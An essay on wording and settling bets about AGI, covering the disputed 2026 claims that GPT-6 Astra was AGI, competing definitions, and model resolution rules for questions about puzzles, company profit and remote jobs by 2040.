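Interest matters more the longer a bet lasts. Caplan (2017) bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity, that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation.

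If the world survives, Caplan will have earned about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could have earned 3% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $147, so the bet was worthwhile only if he thought the world had at least a 73% chance of surviving. Ignoring interest, that minimum would be 50%. Yudkowsky received what amounts to a loan, which a person short of cash might accept without being especially worried about AI.

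Inflation can distort a bet too. At 2.5% annual inflation, Kapor and Kurzweil's $20,000 will be worth about half as much in 2029 as in 2002. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, on terms meant to compensate him for expected inflation. Prices then rose quickly, and Caplan mentioned this as another reason not to concede, since any repayment was losing value. One of Caplan's readers argued that bettors should keep inflation adjustments separate from the odds, because people treat odds as a signal of belief.

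For well-known people, reputation probably matters more than any of these sums. After a bet with Caplan about unemployment, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that such bets turn into contests over relative status, as Caplan (2016) recounts. Caplan has long advertised his perfect betting record, which is surely worth more to him than $500. That gives him a reason to bet only when he is confident, but also to put off conceding. Musk could easily have afforded to lose $10 million, so his failure to accept Marcus's challenge is only weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast. He may not have wanted to give a critic the publicity.

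## Did the claims of September 2026 show that AGI had arrived?

The claims did not show that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang named no standard for checking GPT-6 Astra, and the published results covered only part of what most definitions of AGI require. But well-informed people reached opposite verdicts on the model in the same week, and this could easily happen again in 2040.

### What Brockman and Huang said

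Brockman made his claim at a press briefing on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. He expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", adding that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a firmer statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

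When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Fortune (2026) reported that he had once predicted a single big moment but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

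On 6 September, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that NVIDIA put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that Huang promised it 400,000 more NVIDIA chips in the post.

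This was at least Huang's third announcement that AGI had arrived, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI, which he defined as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. This was a low bar, since he had in mind an app that goes viral and then "kind of dies away", R&D World reported, and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building NVIDIA at zero. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September. Huang may have switched to a stricter definition in between, but he didn't say so.

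### What OpenAI did not claim

OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the word AGI, according to The Next Web. The company promoted Astra in its launch post as "a step change in professional work" (OpenAI). Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, although he also thought AGI was "sort of" here or at least close (Information Age).

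On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory was good enough at controlling and monitoring its models to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer.

OpenAI's president gave a personal opinion, which the company did not adopt. A bet that "OpenAI will announce that it has built AGI" would have led to an argument in September 2026, because the president spoke at the company's own launch event but refused to call his statement a formal declaration.

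### The replies

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Astra scored only 62.7% that way, so it did not meet this condition, regardless of its score with the other harness.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. In remarks quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus's *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* had made a similar complaint about earlier claims, arguing that they confused high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

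Marcus pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage as a better standard. Forrester objects that several of these look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped to develop the definition based on a well-educated adult. The objection is fair. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as making that definition concrete, but one of them is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults could do. Dropping the hardest tasks still wouldn't have helped Huang much, because by Marcus's count AI had not managed any of the ten.

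Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition or measure of AGI was stable enough to support the claim. Johnson's objection, unlike Walsh's, doesn't depend on Astra's weaknesses and would apply even to a much better model.

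Some of the test results were also weaker than the launch suggested. Live Science reported that the firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Astra well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the firm's version of GDPval, a test of office work. Astra also did worse at customer support and at reasoning across long documents. These results were among the most relevant for anyone who defines AGI by valuable work.

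Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised OpenAI for revising its published figures after the launch. OpenAI cut Astra's reported rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0%, then restored the 4.2% figure. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the website, but that change looks harmless because ARC Prize measured both scores, using different reasoning settings.

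### Tests passed, failed and never run

The AGI Society made the most systematic attempt to check the claims. It compared the public evidence about Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950, including several from a survey presented at the society's 2020 conference. It did no testing of its own. The table gives some of this evidence, along with Marcus's verdict on his own tasks.

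| Test | What it asks of a machine | Evidence by 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers can't explain by its design | From earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6%, reported by OpenAI |
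| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business tasks across several applications | 41.4%, reported by OpenAI |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | Do at least eight of ten tasks | None done, according to Marcus |

Astra most clearly passes on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, and most clearly fails on the ten-task list, if Marcus's count is right. The results in between are hard to classify as passes or failures. For example, Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench seems low, but nobody has said what score an AGI would need.

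The AGI Society notes that Astra had not been evaluated on some proposed parts of general intelligence. Physical tests such as the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, require a robot. In that test, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which Astra couldn't attempt without being connected to one. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do, would take far longer than the week between the launch and the report.

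The Turing test evidence from earlier models probably applies to Astra, but the proposed Navier–Stokes proof doesn't, because it came from a more capable model. The AGI Society treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, but warns that a single system may not have all the abilities that several systems have shown.

In its assessment, the published results provide evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but others remain untested and no accepted test combines them. The claims by Brockman and Huang are therefore unproven. They aren't refuted either, because neither man specified which tests Astra had to pass.

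### Superintelligence that can't drive

Elon Musk went further in November, saying that superintelligence had arrived and welcoming the world to the "Singularity", according to NDTV (2026). He was responding to Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

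Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wasn't convinced. He replied on 22 November that AI still lacked "level-5" driving, the ability to drive anywhere a person could. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he wrote, while AI companies have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

NDTV described applause from scientists but reported no independent check of the proof, so as of late November the result had been announced but not established. Even if the proof is correct, it is unclear how much of the work Claude did, because Alpoge described a collaboration.

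If the proof is correct and Claude did most of it, Musk would have strong evidence that AI exceeds nearly everyone at mathematics, but LeCun's point was about the range of AI's abilities. Musser makes the same distinction when he notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is far more impressive than a calculator, but the proof alone doesn't show that the machine can do anything else.

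LeCun's example also has weaknesses. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and those years would count as experience under François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Another pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. This helps Musk's case less than it seems to, because Claude doesn't drive those cars, and one system that drives and another that proves theorems don't make a single general intelligence.

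### Were they using different definitions?

The simplest explanation for the dispute is that people were applying different standards to the same machine:

| Who | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google | Can take on an open-ended range of requests | AGI had arrived by 2023 |
| Huang, in March 2026 | Can create a billion-dollar company | Already achieved |
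| ARC Prize | Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person | No claim that Astra is AGI |
| Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher | Learns and reasons better than people after reading far less | Not yet |
| Marcus | Can do at least eight of ten listed tasks | Not yet |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language becomes general. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet.

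Definitions explain less about Brockman and Huang, who started the argument. The Next Web thought that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but the AGI Society found no particular definition in his remarks. Huang gave a definition in March but left it out in September. Even if everyone had accepted the OpenAI Charter's economic test, someone would still have had to measure Astra against most economically valuable work to get an answer.

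### Is AGI only vague up close?

A second explanation is that AGI was a clear enough idea while it was far away and became vague only as AI approached it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares this to driving from Chicago to the Bay Area. The travelers agree in Nebraska that they have not arrived, but they may start to argue about it near Vacaville, on the outer edge of the region. Knowing the destination was still useful when they set out.

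Brockman's remarks fit this picture. He had expected the arrival of AGI to be obvious, but could not say whether the previous model, the current one or the next would count. This picture would also explain why people argued over whether Astra was AGI when they would never have argued over a 1997 chess computer.

But the edge of the region seems to be very wide. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced AGI in 2023, and Bach still didn't think it had arrived in 2026. The comparison also assumes that progress follows a single road, whereas an AI can be far ahead of people at mathematics and behind a teenager at driving. More progress in mathematics wouldn't help settle the argument between Musk and LeCun.

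If Irving's comparison is right, the dispute should eventually fade. Nobody in the middle of San Francisco wonders whether they have reached the Bay Area, and few people would dispute that an AI was AGI if it could also learn to drive, run a household and do an unfamiliar job.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Some critics say that the search for a date is a mistake. The first atomic bomb was a real milestone because anyone could see that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI is different because no particular level of ability makes a visible difference, and businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. On this view, a company that declares AGI gives nobody a reason to do anything differently, and people can judge only in hindsight whether a system transformed the economy.

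Several events in September fit this argument. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer tied any known payment to AGI, and Altman expected a declaration of AGI to mean nothing. On the first trading day after Huang's post, NVIDIA's shares fell 2%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, but the analyst Gil Luria attributed gains like this to OpenAI having the best model again.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are a better signal than share prices. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise real rates by about one point. If investors had expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would have been near 10%, but Astra's release hardly moved them.

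But investors would have reacted the same way if they thought that AGI would be momentous and that Astra wasn't AGI. Halperin himself thinks that AI has "absolutely" not reached AGI. He had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and had to supervise it for three hours. A few calm days in the markets are also too little evidence to test a claim about decades.

OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity did have immediate consequences that week. The company had designated Astra its first model at that level, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Unlike Brockman's "AGI era",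 this threshold had a written definition and a set of precautions attached.

### What this means for a forecast about 2040

By the end of 2026, several events that someone might have chosen as signs of "AGI by 2040" had already happened. The president of a leading AI company had said that he personally thought AGI was here, and an AI had outplayed ordinary people at games it had never seen. A forecast of either event would have come true 14 years before the deadline, but Marcus, Bach and LeCun still argued that today's AI falls well short of general intelligence.

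Forecasters don't have to concede when a system meets a criterion other than their own. "AGI by 2040" was true by Agüera y Arcas's standard before most people started forecasting it, but it could still turn out false by Bach's. If Bach expects no system to meet his standard by 2040, he could be proved wrong as early as next year, but he can't be proved right until the deadline passes.

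## How should a claim about AGI by 2040 be worded so that it can be settled?

Nobody can settle the claim that "AGI will exist by 2040" as it stands, so forecasters should replace it with several narrower questions. Questions about new puzzles, company profits or a sample of remote jobs can each have a clear answer. But almost every change that makes the wording more precise also makes the question longer or moves it further from what people mean by AGI.

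Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, under which a question is too vague if someone who could see the future still couldn't answer it. A claim about AGI by 2040 fails this test if it doesn't define AGI, because even someone who knew everything about the AI systems of 2040 wouldn't know which definition to apply. For claims like this, Metaculus suggests asking several specific questions on the same theme.

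### How wording fails

A bet on a company's announcement is easy to settle, but it doesn't test whether AGI exists. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a contract that pays out if any company officially announces before 2031 that it has achieved AGI. Traders put the chance at 73%. The rules are clear and exclude phrases such as "AGI-like", but a start-up with some press coverage could meet them by issuing a press release.

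Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words. The prediction market Kalshi ran a bet on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the bet as no, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*.

Even ordinary words that are much less vague than "general intelligence" can make a forecast hard to settle. Traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, bet $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The market first resolved yes, then switched to no after nine days of disputes (The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*). *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026) describes $57 million of trading on whether the rapper Cardi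 B would "perform" at the Super Bowl, where she appeared briefly in the background without a microphone.

The data needed to settle a claim can also become unavailable. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI to write 1,499 questions that would resolve within about three months. An expert checked 100 of them, and three had to be annulled (cancelled without a score) because the required data were unavailable. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. A claim about AGI by 2040 may take 14 years to settle, which gives data sources far more time to disappear than three months does.

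Disputes are rare. Polymarket told reporters that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. But the disputed contracts can be large, and Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) counted $972 million of trading across them. A question about AGI is also much more open to argument than a bet on who wins a football match.

### A question about new puzzles

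A simple draft would be "An AI will match people on the newest ARC test by 2040." It gives no human score or cost limit, and ARC Prize may no longer exist by then. A repaired version could read as follows:

| Part | Puzzle question |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system solves new puzzles at least as well as ordinary adults |
| Threshold | In two trials at least six months apart, it solves at least as large a share of 100 tasks as the adults do |
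| Conditions | Every system uses the same published harness, without internet access or human help, and costs at most ten times the testers' pay per task |
| Source | A public report, with full records, from a test body that takes no money from AI developers |
| Judge | An auditor whom believers and sceptics choose together |
| Deadline | Both trials end by 31 December 2040 (UTC), and the report is out by 30 June 2041 |
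| Fallback | Any independent body may run the trials. If no system has passed and nobody holds a trial in 2038–2040, the judge annuls the question |

For each trial, the developers first freeze their models. Three teams, working separately, then write 60 tasks each. They use at least five formats that no published AI test has used, so practice on old puzzles helps little. Ten adults try each task, and the test body keeps it if at least six finish within half an hour. It then draws 100 of the remaining tasks at random.

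This selection overstates how well people perform. A task that only half of all adults can finish has a 38% chance of qualifying, because six or more of its ten testers may happen to succeed. The human score should therefore come from a new group of adults who try the 100 chosen tasks.

The designers and testers have to keep the tasks secret only until the trial ends, because the test body never uses them again. During the trial, the auditor makes sure that nobody changes or helps the model.

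The Manifold market on a new ARC test shows why these details should be fixed before a question opens. Its creator opened it without a figure for human performance, took one from a news report after the test came out, and decided to ignore the cost limit only when a trader asked about it. ARC Prize also had to correct at least 8 of the 120 public tasks. To handle such errors, the auditor in the puzzle question removes faulty tasks before seeing the AI's answers.

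**A system passes once at great cost.** The cost limit rules out passes that are too expensive. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 would have exceeded it, because each game cost at least 17 times what the human testers were paid. The limit is based on testers' pay, so it needs no adjustment for inflation. Requiring a second trial makes a lucky pass less likely. A system with a 30% chance of passing one trial has a 97% chance of passing at least one of ten, but only a 9% chance of passing two in a row. The test body should also limit each developer to one attempt a year.

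If the organisation running the test closes, another can follow the same rules, but someone has to pay it. Otherwise the forecast partly depends on whether the test gets funded. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of forecasting when AI will play the game Angry Birds better than any human. Few people were working on the problem, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone would try to solve it. The bettors could avoid this by setting money aside now. At the rates ARC Prize paid, they would need about $50,000 a trial for testers' fees, plus the designers' pay.

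If the best model is private and its developer refuses to take part, the question may resolve "no" even though a system could have passed. Accepting the company's own results would fix that but let an interested party decide the outcome. It is better to keep the outside test and change the headline to "An AI will publicly match people on new puzzles by 2040."

The repaired version of the 12-word draft needs a page of rules. It still covers only puzzles, so a system could pass and be unable to hold a job.

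### A question about profit

"OpenAI will make $100 billion in profit by 2040" seems clear, but two accountants could read it differently. This version leaves them less room:

| Part | Profit question |
|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI, or the company that takes over most of its business, earns a large operating profit |
| Threshold | An average of at least $100 billion a year over two consecutive financial years, in 2026 dollars |
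| Conditions | Figures follow US accounting rules, cover the whole group and count employees' pay in shares as a cost |
| Source | Audited annual accounts and the US consumer price index |
| Judge | An accountant named in advance, with a named substitute |
| Deadline | The second year ends by 31 December 2040, and the accounts are out by 30 June 2041 |
| Fallback | If a buyer reports the AI business separately, use those figures. Otherwise annul. If the price index ends, use its official replacement |

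Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. It is a better basis for a profit target than net income, because OpenAI's net income can swing by tens of billions of dollars with the value of its convertible securities.

Metaculus generally prefers to adjust amounts of money for inflation when a question runs for ten years or more. At 2.5% inflation, the adjustment raises the target for 2040 to about $141 billion.

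**The company has a one-off gain.** Suppose it earns $60 billion a year from its normal business, then sells some data centres in 2040 at a gain of $50 billion. Its 2040 profit of $110 billion would pass a one-year test, but its two-year average of $85 billion fails. Using the average means the judge doesn't have to decide which gains are unusual, though a big enough sale could still produce a yes. The average can also exclude a genuine success, such as a company that earns $70 billion in 2039 and $120 billion in 2040 and so averages $95 billion.

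**The company merges.** If Microsoft bought OpenAI, the combined company would start with profits of about $100 billion, nearly all from older products. The judge would therefore need separate figures for the AI business. If there are none, the forecast depends on whether the question is settled as "no" or annulled. The earlier estimate for a simpler profit question gave a 40% chance of "yes" if usable accounts existed, and a 75% chance that they would. Counting missing accounts as a "no" lowers the forecast to 30%, while annulling the question leaves it at 40%. Both forecasts assume the same view of OpenAI's business.

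**The company may keep its best model private.** This doesn't matter if the model earns money, because the profits still appear in the company's accounts. If OpenAI never lists its shares, it could show audited accounts to the named accountant. If it refuses, the judge annuls the question.

One remaining weakness is that the company could raise its operating profit by $60 billion a year in 2039 and 2040 by cutting its research spending by the same amount. A rule against this would require the judge to decide how much research spending was normal.

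None of these fixes makes the profit question a better test of AGI. Counting only profit from AI that replaces whole workers would, but companies don't report that figure, so the accountant would have to guess it.

### A question about remote jobs

"AI will be able to do any remote job by 2040" is closer to what most people mean by AGI. The word "any" causes the same trouble as "every" in the definition of HLMI, since an odd job such as underwater basket weaving, an example from *Best practices for question writing*, could keep the answer at no. Comparing AI with human workers on a sample avoids the problem:

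| Part | Jobs question |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system does a random sample of remote jobs about as well as human workers |
| Threshold | Out of 100 jobs, the number in which its work is acceptable is at most five below the human workers' number |
| Conditions | Each job lasts four weeks. The AI costs no more than the worker's pay and gets no human help beyond what a new employee would get |
| Source | A public report, with full records, from a university or statistics office |
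| Judge | Three experienced supervisors for each job, who vote without knowing which worker is the AI |
| Deadline | All the work ends by 31 December 2040 (UTC), and the report is out by 30 June 2041 |
| Fallback | A trial with at least 50 jobs also counts, with the margin reduced in proportion. If nobody runs one in 2038–2040, annul |

The supervisors judge whether a reasonable employer would keep the worker. If they are strict, they will also rate the human workers lower, which will lower the AI's target.

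The margin of five jobs allows for chance. If the AI and the human workers would each do acceptable work in 90% of all remote jobs, the AI passes about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% without a margin. If the AI's true rate is only 80%, it passes about 18% of the time, but it would pass about 40% of the time with a sample of 20 jobs and the same percentage margin, so the larger sample is worth paying for.

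It would be expensive. At $6,000 a month, the 100 human workers alone would cost $600,000, several times what the researchers paid for all the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

**The test should sample jobs from a list of remote occupations fixed in 2026, weighted by how many people worked in each.** Suppose AI does 80 of every 100 remote jobs by 2038. A sample of the jobs that people still hold in 2040 would come from the other 20, and AI might fail at most of them. Its score would therefore fall as it took over more jobs. A fixed list avoids this problem, but some of the jobs on it will be obsolete by 2040, which makes the test more artificial.

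**The human workers use AI themselves.** Almost all accountants may be using it by 2040. If the test allows this, it compares AI alone with people using AI. Banning AI is closer to the original question, which is about human ability, but workers who are out of practice without it may set a lower standard for AI to meet.

**The judges can tell which worker is the AI.** An AI might finish a week's report in three minutes. The organisers can hold its work back until the human worker's is ready, and show the judges transcripts of calls instead of recordings. But these measures hide the AI's real advantage in speed and leave out tone of voice, which matters in a call centre.

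**A developer chooses what to publish.** *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of office work, out of the launch announcement and system card for Astra. The omission is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own report, though it doesn't show that Astra did badly. As with the puzzles, a private model counts only if its owner lets outsiders test it.

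A merger hardly affects the puzzle or jobs questions, since both are about a system rather than its owner. The jobs question is the closest of the three to a test for AGI, though it leaves out physical work and anything that takes longer than a month to learn.

### Requiring all, most or any

A forecaster could combine the questions into one claim about AGI. Suppose she gives the puzzle question an 80% chance, the jobs question 50% and the profit question 30%. The chance of the combined claim depends on how many of the three she requires, and on how closely they are related:

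| Requirement | Unrelated | Linked by the pace of AI progress | Fully nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| At least two | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| Any one | 93% | 83% | 80% |

The 12% figure comes from multiplying 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. That is correct only if success on one question makes success on the others no more likely, which is hard to believe because faster AI progress would help with all three.

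For the middle column, suppose progress is equally likely to continue or stall. If it continues, the chances are 100% for puzzles, 90% for jobs and 55% for profit. If it stalls, they are 60%, 10% and 5%. The averages are still 80%, 50% and 30%, but the chance of all three is now

0.5 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.55) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.25

This is twice the answer from simple multiplication. In the nested case, OpenAI makes the profit only if AI passes the jobs test, and AI passes the jobs test only if it passes the puzzles. So all three come true if OpenAI makes the profit, which is the hardest, and none comes true if AI fails the puzzles, which are the easiest.

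If meeting any one of the three conditions were enough, the claim would mostly be about puzzles. Requiring all three would make AGI depend on one company's profits, which competition could wipe out. A better claim requires both the puzzles and the jobs, and treats profit as a separate forecast. That claim has a 40% chance of coming true if the puzzles and jobs are unrelated, and a 48% chance if they are linked as above.

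Combining three questions also raises the risk of an annulment. If each question has an 8% chance of being annulled, which is Metaculus's overall rate, and the causes are unrelated, there is a 22% chance that the judge annuls at least one. The combined claim needs a rule for annulled questions. For example, if the claim requires at least two yeses, two could still count as a yes when the third question is annulled.

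### Who will wait 14 years?

Good wording doesn't give people a reason to forecast carefully. Astral Codex Ten notes that gamblers don't want to wait decades to be paid. Their money goes to near-term events instead. The Information reported that bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million.

Suppose a trader thinks a question has a 50% chance of resolving yes in 2040, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in 2040 is worth about 58 cents to her now, so she will pay at most 29 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the answer is yes, and at most 29 cents for the opposite contract. If the yes contract trades between 29 and 71 cents, she doesn't bet at all, so the market price may reveal very little about her beliefs. Investing the stakes and giving the winner the returns would largely solve this.

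People who expect AGI to make money worthless or to end the world have little reason to bet on AGI arriving by 2040, even if they are certain it will, so prediction market prices may understate their view. A public record of stated probabilities avoids this problem, provided that forecasters care about their reputations.

Interim questions give people feedback much earlier. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) opened in July 2025, closed that November and took its answer from ARC Prize's leaderboard. Interim questions for 2040 could include these:

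- Will a system reach an automation rate of 50% on the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2029?
- Will OpenAI report an operating profit in its audited accounts for 2030?
- Will a system match adults in a trial with 30 new puzzles by 31 December 2030?

An interim question is useful if its answer would change the forecast for 2040. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a "yes" on the jobs question at 50%, and the chance that AI will reach the 2029 target at 40%. If AI reaches the target, she will raise her 2040 forecast to 80%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 30%. (These figures are consistent, since 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.) A sceptic who would stay at 10% either way should say so in advance, because the interim result then won't settle their disagreement.

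Interim questions need equally careful wording. Metaculus annulled *How many people will step down of OpenAI’s Executives or Board*, which covered departures "between now and next meeting (10/10)". That wording gives no year or starting date, though this may not be why the question was annulled. Metaculus also annulled *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), about ordering through an AI, 20 days after it opened, although it had drawn 1,300 forecasters.

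Small pilot trials would also test the rules. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. If a pilot in 2029 reveals a similar problem in the jobs question, both sides can agree on a correction before either knows whom it would favor.

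### When a panel has to decide

No set of rules can cover everything that might happen in 14 years. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating general principles along with a procedure for deciding the details later. A question about 2040 needs some of both, because the bettors can fix the number of jobs now but can't know what a job interview will look like in 2040.

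Metaculus uses named judges, called Resolution Councils, for a few especially important questions, and can replace a judge who is unavailable. Replacements matter for a claim about 2040 because if each of three judges has an 80% chance of still being able to serve then, the chance that all three can is only 51%.

The judges should have no financial stake in the result. Polymarket sends its disputes to holders of tokens in a service called UMA, who may vote on their own bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint reports that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had a stake in the outcome. One such voter defended this by saying that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on a case. Paying independent judges for their time is a better way to get them to examine a case carefully.

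Expert judges can still have conflicts of interest. In the market for insurance against debt defaults, committees of major traders decide whether a default has occurred. Critics have accused these committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions, according to a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail*.

A panel is safest with a narrow task, such as deciding whether a replacement test followed the agreed rules or whether a company is OpenAI's successor. If the bettors let it decide whether a system "is really AGI", the bet will be as vague as the claim they started with. When the panel can't apply the rules fairly, it should cancel the bet and return the stakes with interest.
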